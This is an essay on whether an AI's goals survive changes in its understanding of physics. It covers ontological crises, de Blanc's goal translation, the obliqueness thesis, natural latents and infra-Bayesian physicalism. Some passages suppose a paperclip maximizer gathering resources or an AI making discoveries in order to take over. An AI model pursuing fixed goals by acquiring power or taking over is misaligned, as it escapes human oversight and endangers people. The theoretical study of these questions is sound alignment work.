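Suppose an agent wants the largest possible wormhole and then learns the boundary theory. Its goal is still well defined, because each relevant boundary state corresponds to a definite wormhole volume. But if the agent redefines its goal in terms of the boundary theory and discards the old description, it may be unable to tell which states are better. Whether a goal meets the tractability condition of the strong orthogonality thesis may therefore depend on which of two equivalent descriptions the agent uses.

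The agent could avoid much of the trouble by keeping records. If it knew every operation that had acted on the system, it could calculate how long the system had evolved and therefore roughly how large the wormhole was. It could also do fairly well by leaving the wormhole alone, since the volume grows by itself.

*Holographic pseudoentanglement and the complexity of the AdS/CFT dictionary* (Akers, Bouland and colleagues, 2024) separates two kinds of translation that matter for different parts of pursuing a goal. The first is finding the boundary operation that has a chosen effect in the bulk, which existing evidence suggests is usually easy. The second is working out an unknown bulk geometry from copies of the boundary state. The paper shows in toy models that this can be hard for any pair of geometries, even without black holes, if certain standard encryption methods are secure against quantum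 computers.

They compare this to fully homomorphic encryption, which lets someone compute with encrypted data without being able to read it. Similarly, an agent on the boundary might be able to act in the bulk without being able to check whether the action had helped. The comparison is limited because methods for finding the right operation usually assume that the agent already knows the bulk geometry. An agent that didn't know it might be unable to choose a useful action.

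### Goals within the range of a known theory

A goal may keep its meaning after new discoveries in physics even if it isn't defined at the most fundamental level. An effective field theory describes what happens below a certain energy and leaves out the details of what happens above it. Sean Carroll argues in *The Quantum Field Theory on Which the Everyday World Supervenes* (2021) that we can use such a theory to work out the range in which it applies. Once experiments have tested it within some range of energies and interaction strengths, we can be confident that it will remain accurate there, whatever physicists discover outside that range.

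Carroll applies this to what he calls the Core Theory, which combines the Standard Model of particle physics with general relativity. He concludes that its tested range covers everything in everyday life. Black holes, the early universe and dark matter lie outside it. New particles may well exist, but they would have to be too heavy, too short-lived or too weakly interacting to affect a table or a brain.

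By a rough estimate, undiscovered physics at high energies would barely affect everyday matter. Unknown physics at a high energy Λ typically changes a process at a lower energy E by a fraction of about (E/Λ)². Chemical reactions involve around 10 electronvolts per atom, and the most powerful collider reaches about 10¹³ electronvolts. If the new physics starts at the collider's energy, it changes chemistry by about one part in 10²⁴. So even a theory with a completely different ontology, such as one without space, would have to give nearly the same results for a diamond.

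Nineteenth-century chemists might have said something similar about indivisible atoms, and they would have been wrong, since uranium atoms decay even in a drawer and their radiation can fog a photographic plate. Their theory didn't specify the conditions under which it would fail, whereas Carroll says an effective field theory does. His argument still assumes that quantum field theory is the right framework within its range, which he doesn't claim to have proved.

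Designers could define a physical goal within this range, such as maximising iron atoms or stored energy, and count only what exists in weak gravity and at moderate energies and accelerations. Observers would then disagree about the amounts by too little to matter. But this would no longer be a goal about the lowest level of physics. If there is a level beneath the Core Theory, many different states of that level correspond to the same Core Theory state, so each Core Theory state is a macrostate. The goal is stable because it does not depend on the details that new discoveries would change.

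A superintelligence would probably reach the edges of the range much more often than people do. It could safely use unfamiliar physics as a means, for example by drawing energy from a black hole to make more iron, because the iron would still be within the range. Designers would also have to assign a value to outcomes outside the range. A value of zero would make little difference for iron that falls into a black hole, because an atom would reach the singularity within about two days even if the black hole had the mass of ten billion suns. Zero would matter much more if new physics allowed the agent to make vast amounts of something that behaved like iron under conditions no one had tested, because the designers' definition would exclude it even if they would have wanted it to count.

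## A paperclip maker that learns physics: does its goal move to the lowest level?

Designers who limit a goal to the tested range of physics decide in advance what will count toward it, but a paperclip maker might have to decide this for itself. Suppose its model of the world at first contains boxes, wire and paperclips, and its utility function returns the number of paperclips. It then learns chemistry, and later quantum field theory.

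Writers on ontological crises have described four things that could happen to a paperclip maker's goal when the agent learns physics. The agent might translate the goal into the terms of physics, or start valuing whatever paperclips turn out to be made of. It might also keep the old goal and use physics only to make predictions, or end up with a different goal.

### Translating the goal

De Blanc's translation method starts with an old ontology and a new one, each with a finite list of hidden states. At every step the agent acts, the state changes with some probability, and the agent gets a sensor reading that depends on the new state. The method looks for a map φ that turns each new state x into a probability distribution over old states. If U is the old utility function, the new one is

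U′(x) = U(φ(x)),

which here means the average of U over the old states, weighted by the probabilities that φ gives them.

With good maps between the two models, either model can be used to make predictions for the other. To predict an action's effect in the new model, one can translate the current state into the old model, predict the effect there, and translate the result back with a second map. De Blanc adds up the differences between these indirect predictions and the direct ones, in both directions and for every action, and does the same for sensor readings. A search program then adjusts both maps to minimize the total.

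De Blanc tried this on the corridor that turns out to have five locations instead of four. Ten runs from random starting points produced several different answers. In the best one, the two ends match the old ends, and the new second and fourth locations match the old second and third. The new middle location has no counterpart, so φ splits it almost evenly between the old second and third. The agent's goal was to stand at the right-hand end, so U′ is 1 there and 0 everywhere else, as most people would expect. If the old utilities had been 0, 1, 2 and 3 along the corridor, the new ones would be about 0, 1, 1.5, 2 and 3.

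Translating a goal loses some detail, and repeated translation loses more. Suppose the agent had given the second location in its old ontology a value of 1 and the others 0. If it translated this goal to five locations and back ten times using de Blanc's maps, it would end up valuing the second location at about 0.47 and the third at about 0.45. The goal of standing at the right-hand end would stay almost unchanged. An agent that expects several changes of ontology should therefore keep its original goal and translate from that each time.

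De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it is intractable for large ontologies. The map needs a column for every new state, so a paperclip maker could not write down its map from atoms to paperclips, just as it could not store a table of scores for every arrangement of atoms.

One published objection is that the agent shouldn't have to search for a map between its old theory and the new one, because the evidence for the new theory usually suggests one. Special relativity, for example, sets a maximum speed, but its rule for combining velocities also shows how they relate to velocities in Newton's theory.

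Another objection concerns goals that the old model could express only coarsely. Suppose an agent that prefers longer pieces of wire measures them in whole centimetres, then learns to measure in millimetres. If φ rounds down, the agent will value a 39-millimetre piece no more than a 30-millimetre one. One reply is that φ gives probabilities, so it can smooth out such steps, but this works only where the map is blurred, as it is in the middle of the corridor. The objector suggests giving the agent meta-preferences, such as a preference for smooth or simple utility functions, to choose among the new goals that match the old one on average. These meta-preferences would add something that the original goal didn't contain.

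A bad map φ could make the agent's goal depend on every particle by assigning paperclip counts to microstates without regard to their macrostates. Chaos would then leave the agent with almost no way to influence its score. The agent might still do harm by gathering resources to find out whether it could gain some influence.

### Rebinding by default

Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* discusses the same problem less technically. It imagines that people value warmth for its own sake and want the outside world to be warm, not just to feel warm themselves. Scientists then prove that heat is disordered kinetic energy. People might despair because the universe contains only particles and no single particle has a temperature, or they might accept that warmth is jostling particles and still prefer a warm summer to a cold winter. Arbital recommends the second response, on the principle that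 if X turns out to consist of Y, then by default Y should take over X's role in the utility function.

This is a normative rule about how an agent ought to respond, so it doesn't predict how any particular agent will. Arbital argues that "there is really no such thing as heat" is also a normative claim when people use it as a reason to stop caring about warmth. Used that way, the claim implies that heat could be valuable only if it were fundamental, which no experiment can show.

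Arbital admits that an agent that has erased all its feelings about warmth is as consistent as one that values disordered kinetic energy, and that neither wants to become the other. A confused agent therefore can't use consistency to choose between them. Arbital appeals instead to the intuition that it isn't sensible to end up with a utility function that is zero everywhere. Similarly, a paperclip maker that learned about quantum fields and stopped caring about paperclips wouldn't be making a logical error. If its designers wanted it to keep caring, they would have to build that in.

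The problem would be harder if people had come to believe that the valuable thing was not warmth but caloric, the supposed fluid of heat. They could look for the closest thing to caloric in modern physics, perhaps electricity. Arbital suggests that they could instead go back to their original feeling about warmth and attach it to kinetic energy. They could do this because they would still have the feeling, whereas a program whose only record of its goal was a definition of caloric would have nothing earlier to return to.

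The old concept might also turn out to cover two different things. If people had valued the "heat" of fireplaces and of chilli peppers as one thing, they would have to decide whether both still counted after learning that they differ, much as the diamond maximizer had to decide about carbon-14.

A commenter on the article argues that the experience of heat is more basic than kinetic energy, because theories of heat keep changing while the experience stays the same. The commenter regards kinetic energy as a model with limited uses. If the commenter is right, people don't need to rebind anything.

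### Using physics only for prediction

Wei Dai (2012) writes in *Ontological Crisis in Humans* that people mostly keep their everyday concepts. The essay begins with a household robot that collects loose change. The robot's world model treats everyday objects as basic, and its utility function takes a list of them as input. When a prankster replaces the model with one based on modern particle physics, the utility function no longer receives that list, and the robot crashes.

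People can learn particle physics and keep functioning. Dai says that oneself, other people and inert matter are basic in our everyday models, and that our values take input in this form. When we learn physics, we keep these models and values and add rules for using physics only where it improves a prediction. Dai considers this rather clever, because nobody has to work out which movements of particles amount to pain or which pattern of particles is oneself.

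A paperclip maker built this way would use chemistry to choose an alloy and then go back to counting paperclips. It would avoid an ontological crisis because it would keep the model in which its goal is defined.

Dai doubts that people can rely on this approach forever. Everyday concepts may not work for minds that have vast numbers of copies or that merge into groups without clear boundaries. The paperclip maker would probably run into a similar problem much sooner, because it wants as many paperclips as possible. If a bent wire of a million atoms counted as a paperclip, the 10²² atoms in an ordinary one would be enough to make 10¹⁶ of them. An office manager never has to decide whether something too small to see is a paperclip, but few decisions would matter more to the paperclip maker. To decide, it would need a definition that mentions atoms, but not one that mentions quantum fields.

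People disagree about whether humans have ever gone through a real ontological crisis. LessWrong's wiki article *Ontological crisis* gives a believer's loss of faith in God as a clear example. Dai thinks this is at most a mild case, because a world of people and matter isn't very different from a world of gods, people and matter. Replacing all of these with particles would be a much bigger change. One reply was that someone who had derived every duty from God's wishes would have no duties left, but Dai doubted that anyone's values work that way.

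Dai also suggests there may be no principled way to translate human values into physics, because our world models evolved without a plan. A commenter thought it more likely that too many translations would be acceptable.

Another commenter argued that preferences about everyday objects are already about the physical world. One process turns the state of the world into the agent's model, and another turns the model into a value judgement. Together they form a function from physical states to values, much like U(φ(x)), even if nobody writes it down. But this function would score a world of convincing fake paperclips the same as a world of real ones, because both would produce the same model. A description of what the agent wants would have to correct for the model's mistakes.

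### Agents that can't change their ontology

Some agents would never face these choices. One reply to worries about ontological crises is that an agent like AIXI-atomic can't abandon its ontology, because its designers defined both its goal and its prior (the probabilities it starts with) in terms of that ontology. A paperclip maker of this kind would have a physics-level goal only if its designers had given it one from the start.

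### Goals that change as the agent learns

Jessica Taylor, a former researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in 2024 that gaining intelligence tends to change an agent's goals, a view she calls the obliqueness thesis. It rejects both the strong orthogonality thesis and the view that final goals converge on a single point as intelligence increases. Taylor doubts that agents can be divided into beliefs that improve with thinking and values that thinking doesn't change. She uses logical induction as a model because its estimates keep changing with further reasoning but don't all converge on answers that reasoning alone could determine.

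One of Taylor's arguments is that goals should vary with intelligence, because goals are most naturally stated in terms of some ontology and more intelligent agents tend to have more realistic ontologies. She thinks paperclips are most relevant to minds at around the human level and become a less natural thing to care about as a mind learns more.

This argument assumes that the agent has no satisfactory way to translate its old goal into the new ontology. In the ideal case, the new ontology would agree with the old one and only add detail. A homomorphism, which is a map that preserves relations between things, could then carry all the old relations over. Taylor says that historical changes in physics haven't worked like this, so a translation has to warp something. She compares it to discovering that a house has more rooms than you thought, connected in different ways, so the old floor plan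 has to be distorted to fit.

Special relativity gives a simple example of such a warp. In Newton's physics, velocities along a line add up. In Einstein's, if a spaceship travels at half the speed of light and launches a paperclip forwards at half the speed of light relative to itself, the paperclip travels at 0.8 times the speed of light. Physicists can restore simple addition by replacing each speed v with a quantity called rapidity,

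r = artanh(v/c),

where c is the speed of light. Rapidities do add up, but they no longer measure how far something travels per second.

At everyday speeds, rapidity is almost equal to speed divided by c, so a goal stated in Newtonian terms doesn't determine which of the two quantities to keep. Suppose an agent wants two paperclips to have the greatest possible total speed. It can send both at 0.6c, or one at 0.9c and the other at 0.2c. The first option has a higher total speed, 1.2c against 1.1c, but a lower total rapidity, 1.39 against 1.67.

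De Blanc's method chooses a translation by minimising a measure of mismatch. Taylor questions why anyone should trust a particular measure, and says the choice seems more like a preference than something rationality can settle.

For ordinary paperclips, the difference between Newtonian and relativistic physics is tiny. Simply adding two velocities of 10 metres per second gives an answer that is wrong by about one part in 10¹⁵. Taylor is right that real theory changes don't preserve everything, but the effect on a goal depends on whether the goal involves conditions where the theories noticeably disagree. A superintelligence's goals may involve such conditions more often than ours do.

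Taylor says she would change her mind if someone found a satisfactory translation. Dai replied that the lack of one so far is very weak evidence that the problem can't be solved. Taylor's rough guess is that intelligence and values are 3 degrees apart, where 90 degrees would mean they are independent, though she admits it is unclear what question this answers. A commenter suspected the angle was 60 degrees.

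Gillis, in *The Orthogonality Thesis & Ontological Crises*, goes further, arguing that an AI can't do pioneering science unless it is open to changes in its values. On this view, an AI rigid enough to stay with paperclips couldn't make the discoveries it needed to take over. But being open to new theories doesn't seem to require being open to new goals. An agent that used physics only for prediction could replace its physics completely and still want paperclips.

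### Concepts that survive a change of model

A concept can sometimes carry over even when the theories around it don't match. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem on natural latents, which may help explain how the concept of diamond could survive a change in physics, applies to paperclips too. Alice and Bob again make the same predictions, here about two observations, X₁ and X₂, but explain them with different hidden variables. Each hidden variable Λ has to account for everything the observations have in common, so that

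P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ).

Alice can then be sure that Bob's variable determines hers if and only if she could work hers out from X₁ alone and also from X₂ alone.

Suppose X₁ and X₂ are the exact shapes of two paperclips from the same machine, and Alice's variable is their shared design. She can work out the design from either paperclip. Once she knows it, the small dents in one paperclip don't help her predict the dents in the other. Bob describes the paperclips in terms of atoms and has no word for their design. But his model has to explain why the two paperclips are alike, and whatever explains this must contain enough information to work out the design.

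Anything weaker would fail because Bob could use X₁ itself as his hidden variable. Someone who already knows X₁ can learn nothing more about it from X₂. Alice's variable could then be a function of Bob's only if she could work it out from X₁ alone. The same reasoning applies to X₂.

In one of Wentworth and Lorell's examples, the conditions hold only approximately. Someone tosses a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes which side came up more often, and then does the same again. The two results usually match unless the coin is nearly fair. The theorem then guarantees that anyone who knows the coin's bias can work out the more common side with an average uncertainty of about 0.058 bits, compared with one bit without any information.

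This weakens Taylor's argument, because it shows that a concept can carry over without a homomorphism between the theories as a whole. But an agent that learns physics may not meet the theorem's conditions. The theorem requires both models to make the same predictions, and agents usually adopt a new theory because it makes better ones. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that their guarantee can fail when the predictions agree only approximately. They say that a version based on Solomonoff induction, the method of prediction behind AIXI, partly avoids this problem.

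The models have to agree only about X₁ and X₂. An agent can therefore apply the theorem to paperclips in a box, where old and new physics make practically the same predictions, but it can't rely on the theorem for paperclips moving near the speed of light, where the predictions differ.

The result also requires each observation to determine the concept almost completely. Wentworth and Lorell thought they had extended it to concepts for which each observation gives only partial evidence, but they found a fatal flaw in the proof, and the question is still open. A commenter notes that people often care about things that ordinary sensors can't determine. Whether an animal is in pain might be an example.

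The theorem is about information, so it doesn't limit how much computation a translation takes. It also doesn't give the agent a reason to keep its goal, so an agent might be able to find every paperclip in its new model and still stop caring about them.

### What physics students show

The 2026 online essay *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* argues that a brilliant paperclip maximizer, though possible, might lose to agents that pursue power and intelligence more directly. Keeping an everyday goal would take extra work, because the maximizer would have to keep its concept of a paperclip coherent through every change in ontology and keep translating between physics and bent wire.

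The essay doesn't estimate how large this burden would be, and the rivals would have similar burdens. Power and intelligence aren't basic quantities in physics either, and an agent that wants more of them still has to plan in terms of things like computers and factories. Critics also pointed out that the orthogonality thesis is about which minds someone could build, and doesn't imply that competition would favour every goal equally.

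Others questioned whether a change in ontology affects goals at all. One commenter wrote that people keep their goals through such changes "super easily", since physics students don't usually change their taste in art or stop having sex after a course on quantum mechanics. Another replied that some changes could well affect one's goals, such as ceasing to believe in a creator or changing one's view of what makes someone the same person. A defender of the essay objected that a course doesn't make students vastly more intelligent. The first commenter answered that if students would lose their goals only by becoming far more intelligent, then the change in ontology isn't what causes the loss.

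The physics students are good evidence that someone can learn a very different ontology and keep the same goals, but weaker evidence about what happens when a new ontology replaces the old one. A student who can calculate the energy levels of hydrogen still thinks about friends and paintings in everyday terms, as Dai describes. The coin-collecting robot, by contrast, lost its everyday model altogether.

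### Which outcomes lead to a physics-level goal

If the paperclip maker translates its goal into fundamental physics, the new goal is physics-level by definition, because U′ takes microstates as input. But the agent still wants the same things. If φ maps two microstates to the same probability distribution over old states, U′ assigns them the same value, so the agent gains no new preferences about particles. Rebinding has much the same result if the agent identifies paperclips with certain arrangements of quantum fields.

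For its goal to move fully to the lowest level, the agent would also have to discard the concept of a paperclip and keep only the physical definition. Any later translation would then start from that definition and carry over its mistakes. The agent has little reason to discard the everyday concept, which takes up almost no memory, is much easier to use when planning, and lets the agent correct the definition if its theory of physics turns out to be wrong.

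An agent that uses physics only for prediction doesn't adopt a goal defined over physics. An observer could still describe it as maximising some function of microstates, but any agent can be described that way.

If the goal changes, Taylor's argument doesn't imply that it will move to fundamental physics. She rejects the idea that all goals converge, and a better-informed mind might find mathematical patterns more natural to care about than quantum fields. The 2026 essay predicts that if goals did converge, they would converge on greater intelligence, which is no closer to fundamental physics than paperclips are.

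## An agent that values computations on any physics

A paperclip maker that translates its goal into the terms of physics may have to translate it again whenever its theory of physics changes. Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, has proposed defining the goal in terms of which programs the universe runs and what they output, since every theory of physics can share these terms. *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (Kosoy and Appel, 2021) develops this idea into a mathematical theory of how an agent inside the universe should form beliefs and make decisions.

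They first consider a simpler plan of keeping an ontology that contains paperclips and requiring every physical theory to come with a map into it, much like de Blanc's φ. They object that this would distort how the agent chooses between theories. Agents such as AIXI favour theories with short descriptions. If a description already includes paperclips, it takes only a few more words to add that a constant of nature doubles whenever all paperclips are red. The agent would have to take this addition seriously, although "all paperclips are red" is an enormously complicated condition in terms of quantum fields.

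AIXI has the same problem with its own observations. In episode 14 of the podcast AXRP (Filan 2022), Kosoy imagines someone throwing a towel over an AI's camera. If the AI describes the world through its camera, "every pixel is black" is a simple event, so the AI can't easily dismiss the idea that the laws of physics change when every pixel goes black.

### Sets of probabilities

An agent smaller than its world may not have any hypothesis that describes that world completely. Infra-Bayesianism, the account of uncertainty behind Kosoy and Appel's theory, lets the agent leave some questions open by using a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. The agent judges each action by its expected utility under the least favourable distribution in the set.

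Suppose the agent knows only that the chance of rain is between 20% and 60%. A bet that pays 10 units if it rains is worth at least 2, and the agent values the bet at that minimum, so it would prefer a guaranteed payment of 3. An agent that assumed a 40% chance, the middle of the range, would value the bet at 4 and choose it over the payment.

Kosoy gave Filan a reason not to settle on a middle value. Suppose an agent sees one bit a day. The bits on even days follow a pattern it could learn, but none of its hypotheses covers the bits on odd days. An ordinary Bayesian agent may then fail to learn the even-day pattern. If an agent instead uses a set of distributions that doesn't constrain the bits on odd days, and the set contains the true distribution, its expected utility will be at least the worst-case value it calculated.

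### Beliefs about physics and programs together

Each hypothesis in the theory has its own set of possible physical histories, described in terms of tennis balls, atoms, quantum fields or anything else. Each hypothesis also includes a joint belief about these histories and the outputs of programs.

The programs come from a fixed list, and a "computational universe" assigns an output to every program on it. If there are ten programs and each prints 0 or 1, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 computational universes. The agent doesn't know which one is correct, because it hasn't worked out what all the programs do. Some programs never halt and so have no output, but assigning them one is harmless because nothing the agent observes could contradict it.

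The belief has to be joint because physical events carry information about programs. If a computer is checking whether 13,872,901,381 is prime, what appears on its screen depends on the answer. The agent can learn about the program by seeing the screen, and it can predict what the screen will show by working out the answer another way.

### The bridge transform

The agent also needs a rule for deciding which programs run in a given physical world. In Kosoy and Appel's theory, the universe runs a program if the physical world would be different had the program produced a different output. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025), which presents a later version of the theory with mathematics by Kosoy, illustrates this with 7 × 9. If nothing in the universe depends on whether the answer is 63 or 42, then no working calculator has ever multiplied the two numbers, and nobody has ever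 laid out objects in a 7-by-9 grid.

The bridge transform is the formal version of this rule. It takes a joint belief about physics and programs and attaches a set α of computational universes to each physical history. If a program has the same output in every member of α, the physical universe runs that program. The transform allows a set α only if replacing the actual computational universe with any other member of α still gives a belief that the original hypothesis permits.

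In one example, a program prints 0 or 1, and there are two hypotheses about physics. The particle world contains a single particle, which is on the left if the output is 0 and on the right if it is 1. The field world contains a single field, which vibrates either slowly or fast. The probability of a slow vibration is 80% if the output is 0 and 20% if it is 1. The agent has no idea what the output is.

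The particle's position always reveals the output, so the particle world runs the program. The field reveals it less reliably. Its behaviour is the same as if it followed the output 60% of the time and vibrated slowly or fast at random the other 40%, since 60% + 20% = 80%. Kosoy and Appel prove that the highest possible probability that the program doesn't run is the overlap between the two distributions:

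1 − ½ × (|0.8 − 0.2| + |0.2 − 0.8|) = 0.4.

Now let the agent's utility be 1 if the universe runs the program and 0 if it doesn't. In the worst case, its expected utility is 1 in the particle world and 0.6 in the field world. The two worlds have no physical states in common, but the agent can still average these numbers. If it considers the two hypotheses equally likely, the average is 0.8. If it could raise the field's reliability from 80% to 90%, the average would rise to 0.9. The agent can therefore work towards its goal without knowing whether the world consists of particles or fields.

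The agent can also use the bridge transform to find itself, by looking for its own source code among the programs that run. For example, a hypothesis predicts that the agent will see a red room if the physical world depends on which hand the agent's program would raise when it sees a red room. The agent doesn't need a separate rule to connect the laws of physics to its camera.

### What such an agent can want

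The agent's utility function takes two inputs, the outputs of the programs and the set α. A selfish agent might want the universe to run the agent's own program with the experience of a warm bath as input. For a diamond maximizer, the designers would choose a theory of physics that defines diamond and write a program that simulates that theory. A history full of diamond counts as real if the universe runs the simulation of it, and the agent's score comes from the best real history.

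Kosoy and Appel say the designers could define diamond by its chemical properties or by its quantum structure, and that there is no single right choice. Either way, the designers still need a list of physical things for the definition. The theory's main advantage is that the things on this list no longer have to be the basic constituents of the real world. The agent keeps a utility function, which Demski would give up, and discovering new basic constituents doesn't leave that function undefined. Kosoy and Appel prove that when a new theory only adds detail beneath the old one, the agent's beliefs about which programs run stay at least as precise as before.

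The diamond maximizer AIXI-atomic stopped caring about the diamonds around it once it concluded they were simulated. Kosoy's agent would go on valuing them, because it values simulated diamonds as much as any others. For the same reason, it might simulate a universe full of diamond instead of making any. An atom-by-atom simulation would probably take more matter than the diamonds themselves, but if the designers had defined diamond in a coarser theory, an ordinary computer might be enough.

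The number of copies of a simulation also doesn't matter in Kosoy's theory. A program either runs with a certain input or it doesn't, so running it again adds nothing. Kosoy argues that nobody can say in general where one copy ends and another begins. Two servers running the same simulation in different rooms look like two copies, but it is much less clear whether a single computer that calculates every byte twice, to guard against errors, counts as two.

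Strangely, this seems to let an agent that wants live cells in the Game of Life increase its score without doing any more work. Kosoy and Appel's definition for cellular automata requires the universe to compute each cell's state from its earlier surroundings, and identical surroundings need only one computation. If evenly spaced blocks fill the grid, a cell can have only nine different positions in the pattern, so a fixed number of computations would be enough to make a grid of any width count as real.

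### The monotonicity principle

The theory in its original form can't represent an agent that wants a program not to run. Suppose the agent's utility is −1 if the universe runs the program and 0 if it doesn't. In the field world, the bridge transform allows the probability that the program doesn't run to be anything from 0 to 40%. In the worst case the program certainly runs, so the expected utility is −1. It would still be −1 if the field didn't depend on the program's output, because some finer structure within the field might. The agent therefore has no reason to try to prevent the program from running.

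The general rule, which Kosoy and Appel call the monotonicity principle, is that running an additional computation can never make things worse. It follows from doubt about whether known physics is the lowest level. As Kosoy explained to Filan, quantum fields might consist of something smaller that runs programs simulating suffering people, and an agent that plans for the worst case has to assume that such programs are already running.

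If an agent's only possible experiences are of a red room and a green room, then under this principle the worst outcome is having neither experience and the best is having both. More generally, the principle implies that destroying everything is always the worst possible outcome, and that creating another world that has no contact with this one is never bad. Many people disagree, because they can imagine worlds so full of suffering that it would be better for those worlds not to exist.

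Kosoy and Appel don't claim to have resolved this conflict. They think the most plausible explanation is that humans aren't perfect physicalists, since nothing in their evolution required them to be. They also suggest that someone who prefers death to a terrible life may assign some probability to an afterlife, or that people should simply accept the principle.

They think the practical harm might be small. An AI that applied the principle to its user's values would go wrong if it had to choose between destroying everything and something even worse, but by then something else would probably have gone terribly wrong. It might also create separate worlds for users who disagree, and a world designed for Alice could contain things Bob considers atrocities. This second case seems harder to dismiss, because an AI that serves many people will often face disagreements among them.

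*Infra-Bayesianism naturally leads to the monotonicity principle* argues that the problem doesn't come only from the physicalist part of the theory. An infra-Bayesian agent plans as if a malevolent deity named Murphy controlled whatever it is unsure about. According to the essay, the principle follows from this way of planning and certain reasonable extra assumptions. It concludes that infra-Bayesianism has a significant flaw. If the argument is right, the principle could reappear elsewhere even if Kosoy removed it from the bridge transform.

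The 2025 version does remove it from the bridge transform, by keeping only beliefs in which the universe runs as little computation as the hypothesis allows. In the field world, the program then has a 60% chance of running. An agent that dislikes the program has an expected utility of −0.6, and can raise this to 0 by making the field ignore the output.

A drawback of this change is that learning something can introduce possibilities that the agent had ruled out. Suppose a world has only one possible physical state, and the agent knows nothing about the program's output. The revised transform implies that the program doesn't run. If the agent then learns that the output is 1, the transform implies that the program does run, although the physical description is the same. In the original theory, the agent would have considered it possible from the start that the program runs.

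Kosoy and Appel mentioned a fix of this kind in 2021 and expected it to harm the agent's ability to learn. Whether it does remains open because the framework still has no learning theory, which *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* calls the biggest remaining gap. Kosoy still thinks an agent can learn that a program is running but can't become confident that it isn't.

### The computing power it needs

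The bridge transform can be applied literally only to the smallest examples. Ten programs and 1,024 computational universes give 2¹⁰²⁴, or about 10³⁰⁸, possible sets α. A realistic list of programs would also have to include the agent's own program with every history of observations it might receive.

Kosoy said that whether anyone could compute what such an agent would do depends on the hypotheses it starts with. If it uses AIXI's prior limited to programs of bounded size and running time, the calculation is possible but takes an extremely large amount of computation. In ordinary reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards, some simpler kinds of hypothesis allow efficient methods. Kosoy had preliminary results suggesting that some infra-Bayesian versions are about as easy, but described the general question as very much open.

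The number of sets α doesn't by itself make the goal intractable, just as the number of particle arrangements doesn't rule out maximising energy. Someone who watches a calculator show 63 can tell it has multiplied 7 by 9 without listing any computational universes. Similarly, an agent could recognise many programs from a few large-scale facts about the computers that run them. But Kosoy and Appel don't give a general method for this, and they say the computational complexity of the bridge transform still needs study.

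### Whether the goal is still about physics

The change from classical to quantum physics is a good test of whether the goal survives new discoveries. Kosoy and Appel's original hypotheses assume that the universe has a definite physical history, which quantum mechanics doesn't straightforwardly provide. *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* adapts the theory by giving each measurable quantity its usual quantum probabilities and leaving the correlations between quantities open.

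The adapted theory doesn't match the standard predictions exactly, but it approximately agrees with them about observations that are very likely or very unlikely under the standard theory. The work describes the framework as "somewhat tentative" and says that part of the bridge transform's definition doesn't yet seem fully principled. The utility function could stay the same when the physics changed, but researchers had to work out a new connection between physics and programs.

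Kosoy told a reader that the theory solves the problem of ontology by asserting that facts about computations are the correct ontology. This replaces goals about physics with goals about computations. A wish for iron atoms in a crate can't be expressed in the theory. The closest substitute is a wish for a program that simulates iron atoms in a crate, which a computer anywhere in the universe could satisfy while the real crate stayed empty. The substitution is easier to accept for goals about people's lives, at least for those who think a mind is a computation.

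The agent still has to connect its goal to microstates. Whether a system runs a program depends on how its physical state would differ if the program's output were different, and that difference could be in any detail of the state. This is easy to check for a computer built to show its results, but much harder for a cubic metre of air. An agent that wants to prevent a certain program from running would have to consider the air too.

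Which programs count as running may also depend on what the agent knows. If a hypothesis already includes the fact that 2 + 2 = 4, the bridge transform always counts that calculation as running. Entropy defined by an observer's ignorance has a similar weakness. Kosoy and Appel reply that an agent's knowledge is part of the physical world, so once the agent has learned a fact, that fact is present in the universe. A second agent that knew the first was rational would have to agree. They haven't proved in general that agents with different knowledge will agree about which programs are running, and they list this as an open problem.
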